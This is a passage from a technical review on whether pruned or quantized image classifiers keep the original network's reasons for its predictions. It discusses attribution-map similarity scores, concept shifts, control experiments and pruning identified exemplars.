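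Pachon, Renza and Ballesteros (2023), in *Is My Pruned Model Trustworthy?*, combine three measures into one number, the PE-score. The first is the structural similarity between the original and pruned networks' attribution maps, based on brightness, contrast and local patterns. The second is the intersection over union of the maps' highlighted regions. The third is the variance of the network's confidence in the class. The score averages over the images of each class, then weights the classes by their share of the dataset.

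They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on COVID-19 images with two pruning methods, one of which ranks filters by their weights, as Li and colleagues did. On CIFAR-10 the score fell as the pruning rate rose, whichever method produced the maps. With maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, it stayed above 0.87 up to 50% pruning, where accuracy had dropped by less than a point. At 96% pruning, accuracy was about 10 points lower but the score was still around 0.81, which suggests that the score is not very sensitive. Grad-CAM also gave lower scores than Grad-CAM++ for the same pruned network, so a threshold for trust would not carry over from one map method to another.

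Pachon and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy and the PE-score at several pruning rates. If accuracy fluctuates while the score falls, they advise comparing the maps directly and trusting a pruned network only if its map closely resembles the original's. This makes sense when the pruned network is used as a stand-in for the original. As a general rule for trust, however, it assumes that the original relied on the right features, and it would lead users to distrust a pruned network that had stopped using a watermark. A later score, *Sp2PS*, also evaluates maps, both spatially and spectrally.

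Even highly similar saliency maps don't necessarily mean that two networks rely on the same features. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared a network trained on the true labels with one trained on shuffled labels, which could only memorize them and did no better than guessing on new images. When given a handwritten digit, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit for the network trained on shuffled labels, and an analyst could have mistaken that network's Integrated Gradients map for a legitimate one. Such maps partly trace the shapes in the image, so a pruned network's map will resemble the original's regardless of which features either network uses.

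Compression without pruning can also change a network's explanations while its accuracy stays competitive. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) stored weights with 8 bits instead of 32 and compared maps from LIME, a method that alters parts of an image and fits a simple model to the results. The compressed network's maps had a correlation of 0.987 with the original's for DenseNet161 but only 0.228 for EfficientNet-B0, which still had competitive accuracy.

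### Concepts for birds and skin lesions

Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, compared concepts as well as maps. They pruned individual weights from a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of 200 bird species and an Inception-V3 trained to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. In each of 14 rounds, they removed 10% of the remaining weights and fine-tuned the network, which left $0.9^{14} \approx 23\%$ of the original weights.

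To find the concepts, they first trained a classifier to detect 108 visual properties, such as a hooked bill, from the network's internal activations. A linear classifier then predicted the species from those properties alone. The properties with the largest weights for a species are its leading concepts. For skin lesions, they used eight concepts from another dataset.

The most important concepts changed a great deal with pruning. For a house sparrow, the unpruned network's top three were a grey breast, black upperparts and brown as the main colour. With 23% of the weights left, they were the grey breast, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill. For malignant lesions, the unpruned network's top three were all clinically relevant, but after heavy pruning they included a typical pigment network, which is not a sign of malignancy. Ghosh and Batmanghelich also compared Grad-CAM maps by eye, and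 these increasingly included background as well as the bird.

By a rough count from their main table, which lists the top three concepts for each of ten species, 19 of the unpruned network's 30 leading concepts were still in the top three with 90% of the weights left, 12 with 73% left, and 6 with 23% left. Even 6 is more than chance, since two random choices from the 108 concepts would share fewer than one of the 30 on average.

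The loss of 11 concepts after such light pruning could mean that the network now relied on different concepts, but the lists also look noisy. With 73% of the weights left, all three leading concepts for the white pelican involved yellow plumage. Many concepts also overlap. A bird with a brown breast usually has brown underparts, so a linear classifier can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on its predictions.

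The lists also describe a new classifier that Ghosh and Batmanghelich trained for each pruned network, rather than the network's own output layer. On the bird images, with about 28% of the weights left, the network's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 48%, while the concept classifier's fell only from 75.7% to 66%. The pruned network's activations therefore still contained information that its output layer did not use. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from that layer or from too little fine-tuning.

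Ghosh and Batmanghelich suggest that the changed concepts may explain the drop in accuracy. But both got worse with pruning, so the experiment can't show whether one caused the other. The heavily pruned bird network would also be a poor stand-in for the original on accuracy alone, which had almost halved. Frankle and Bau found concepts more stable in ResNet-50, where a little over half of the interpretable units kept their concept under much heavier weight pruning.

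### A fragile method or a different computation

If a map changes after pruning, the network may now use other parts of the image, or the explanation method may be sensitive to changes that hardly affect what the network computes. Tan's results support the second possibility, because removing the neurons had so little effect on performance. Ghosh and Batmanghelich favour the first, and the large loss of accuracy in their experiment makes it plausible that the computation had changed. An unfaithful map would be a problem for either use of the pruned network, but a map that faithfully shows a change in how the network makes its predictions is a problem only if the network stands in for the original.

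A useful control is to edit the original network without changing its function. The outputs stay the same after deleting a channel with γ = 0 and β = 0, or after the rescaling of γ, β and outgoing weights. If an attribution map changes after such an edit, the change is an artifact of the attribution method. For methods with random steps, such as LIME, repeating the calculation on the unchanged network shows how much the maps vary between runs.

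*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) uses this kind of noise floor, although for tabular data and without pruning. Grouping people's ages into bands changed the predicted class in only 0.8 to 5.8% of cases. But in 46 to 100% of cases, it changed the credit that SHAP, another attribution method, gave to age by more than 95% of the random fluctuations in that credit. According to the paper, there was some reason for the explanations to change, since the input had changed. Comparing a change with the noise floor can show that it is real, but can't establish whether it is correct.

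When the two networks' maps disagree about part of an image, researchers can alter that part to test whether each network relies on it. Suppose the original's map highlights only a pelican, while the pruned network's map also highlights the water. Researchers could replace the water with grass in many photographs and compare how much each network's confidence falls. If only the pruned network loses confidence, it has come to rely on the water, and the change in its map reflects a real change in the network. If neither loses confidence, the pruned network's map is probably misleading. If both do, the original also relied on the water, although its map didn't show this. Because pruned networks can be sensitive to any alteration, researchers also need to test changes of the same size elsewhere in the image.

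Comparing the networks' internals does not require maps. Ansuini, Medvet and colleagues (2020) compared the hidden-layer activations of weight-pruned convolutional networks with those of unpruned ones. A close match would suggest that pruning preserved the computation, but a mismatch is harder to interpret because later layers can compensate for changes in earlier units.

Even if the pruned network does use different evidence, pruning need not be the cause. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained networks with the same architecture several times, changing only the random seed, the order of the images or the dropout rate. Accuracy was similar each time. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from an attribution map which of two networks it came from. If its accuracy on a pair of networks $(a,b)$ is $M_{(a,b)}$, and they compare α pairs, the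 consistency is

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_{(a,b)} 2\,\big|M_{(a,b)} - 0.5\big| .$$

Maps that the classifier can't tell apart give $M = 0.5$ and a consistency of 1. For four small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits with different seeds, the classifier was correct about 97.5% of the time, which gives a consistency of 0.05. Across all the neural networks in the study, including one for chest X-rays, consistency averaged about 0.33. Support vector machines, a simpler kind of model, reached 0.94.

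This is a strict measure. The classifier can separate two sets of maps that look alike to a person if they differ slightly in the same few pixels. Watson and colleagues also measure its accuracy on the maps it was trained on, and with large images it may have partly memorized them. Retraining alone can change maps systematically, and comparing one pruned network with one original can't separate that change from the effect of pruning.

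The right baseline depends on how the pruned network got its weights. If researchers fine-tuned it for 40 passes, they should also train several unpruned copies of the original for 40 more passes, with the images in different orders. If they retrained it from random weights, as Liu, Sun and colleagues did with slimmed networks, they should compare it with unpruned networks trained from new random weights. Pruning has changed the reasons for the network's classifications only if pruned networks differ from the original by more than these unpruned networks do on tests such as the one with the pelicans.

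### Images on which the networks disagree

The most direct sign that a pruned network can't stand in for the original is that the two label the same image differently. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for such images in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* To allow for variation between training runs, they trained 30 unpruned networks and 30 networks at each level of weight pruning, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. For each test image, they compared the most common label from the unpruned networks with the most common label from the networks at a given pruning level. If the two labels differ, the image is a pruning identified exemplar, or PIE.

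They also tested whether each class had gained or lost accuracy relative to the overall change. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and, for comparison, for a version that stores the unpruned weights in 16 bits.

| Networks | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant change | PIEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
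| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

At 90% pruning, accuracy fell by about 4 points, but the most common predicted label changed for 10.27% of the test images. Among the affected classes, the average decline was larger than the average improvement.

At 30% pruning, the evidence for a change is weak. Hooker and colleagues tested 1,000 classes at a significance level of 5%, so chance alone would produce about 50 significant results, close to the 68 they found. Pruning 30% also produced fewer PIEs than rounding the weights to 16 bits, which should leave nearly all predictions unchanged. Around 2,000 PIEs may therefore be close to the number this method finds without any pruning. Comparing two separate groups of 30 unpruned networks would show whether it is. The effects at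 70% and 90% are much too large to explain this way.

A changed majority can also reflect a very small shift. If 16 of 30 unpruned networks call a picture a rock crab and 14 of 30 pruned ones do, with the rest choosing fiddler crab, the picture is a PIE. If the number choosing rock crab falls from 29 to 16, the picture is not a PIE, although far more networks have changed their answer.

Many PIEs are difficult even for unpruned networks. On ImageNet, these networks correctly classified 39.81% of a sample of PIEs, compared with 81.20% of other images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 participants to describe 1,230 images without telling them which were PIEs.

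| Property of the image | PIEs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or impossible to infer | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Class closely resembles others | 43.55% | 8.9% |
| Abstract form, such as a cartoon | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Blurred, framed or otherwise corrupted | 13.72% | 14.37% |

A photograph of a canoe and a paddle has two reasonable labels, so a network that switches from one to the other after pruning isn't necessarily worse. It may now rely on a different object, in which case its explanation should change too.

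Pruned networks also differed more from the originals on images unlike the training data. With 90% of the weights removed, networks were 40% less accurate, in relative terms, than the unpruned networks on images with shot noise (grainy speckle), and about 8% less accurate on images with altered brightness. A pruned network that matches the original on clean test photographs may therefore behave quite differently on images from a poor camera.

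Later studies extended the method to images with several correct labels and to text. *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* (2023) compared 30 unpruned and 30 weight-pruned networks on chest X-rays, which may show several diseases at once. For each image, the researchers averaged the predictions within each group and compared how the two groups ranked the diseases. They defined PIEs as the 5% of images with the lowest rank correlation. *As easy as PIE* (2025), a study of language models, points out that a fixed 5% can't show how many images pruning affects, and that images outside it may still have different predictions. It instead counts an example as a PIE if the two groups' predictions differ on even one label.

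Zhang also traced the damage to particular classes inside weight-pruned vision transformers by finding a circuit for each class, a small set of internal nodes that is enough to recognize it. Classes with larger circuits in the unpruned network lost more accuracy at 90% pruning. After removing 70% of the weights in one step, Zhang restored those that belonged to a class's own circuit. This undid 95% of the class's accuracy loss under one pruning rule and 82% under a rule that removes weights by size. Restoring the same number of weights chosen by the best of five simpler scores undid only about 65%. Zhang did not count some other selections as repairs because they raised a class's accuracy only by making the network predict that class for other images too.
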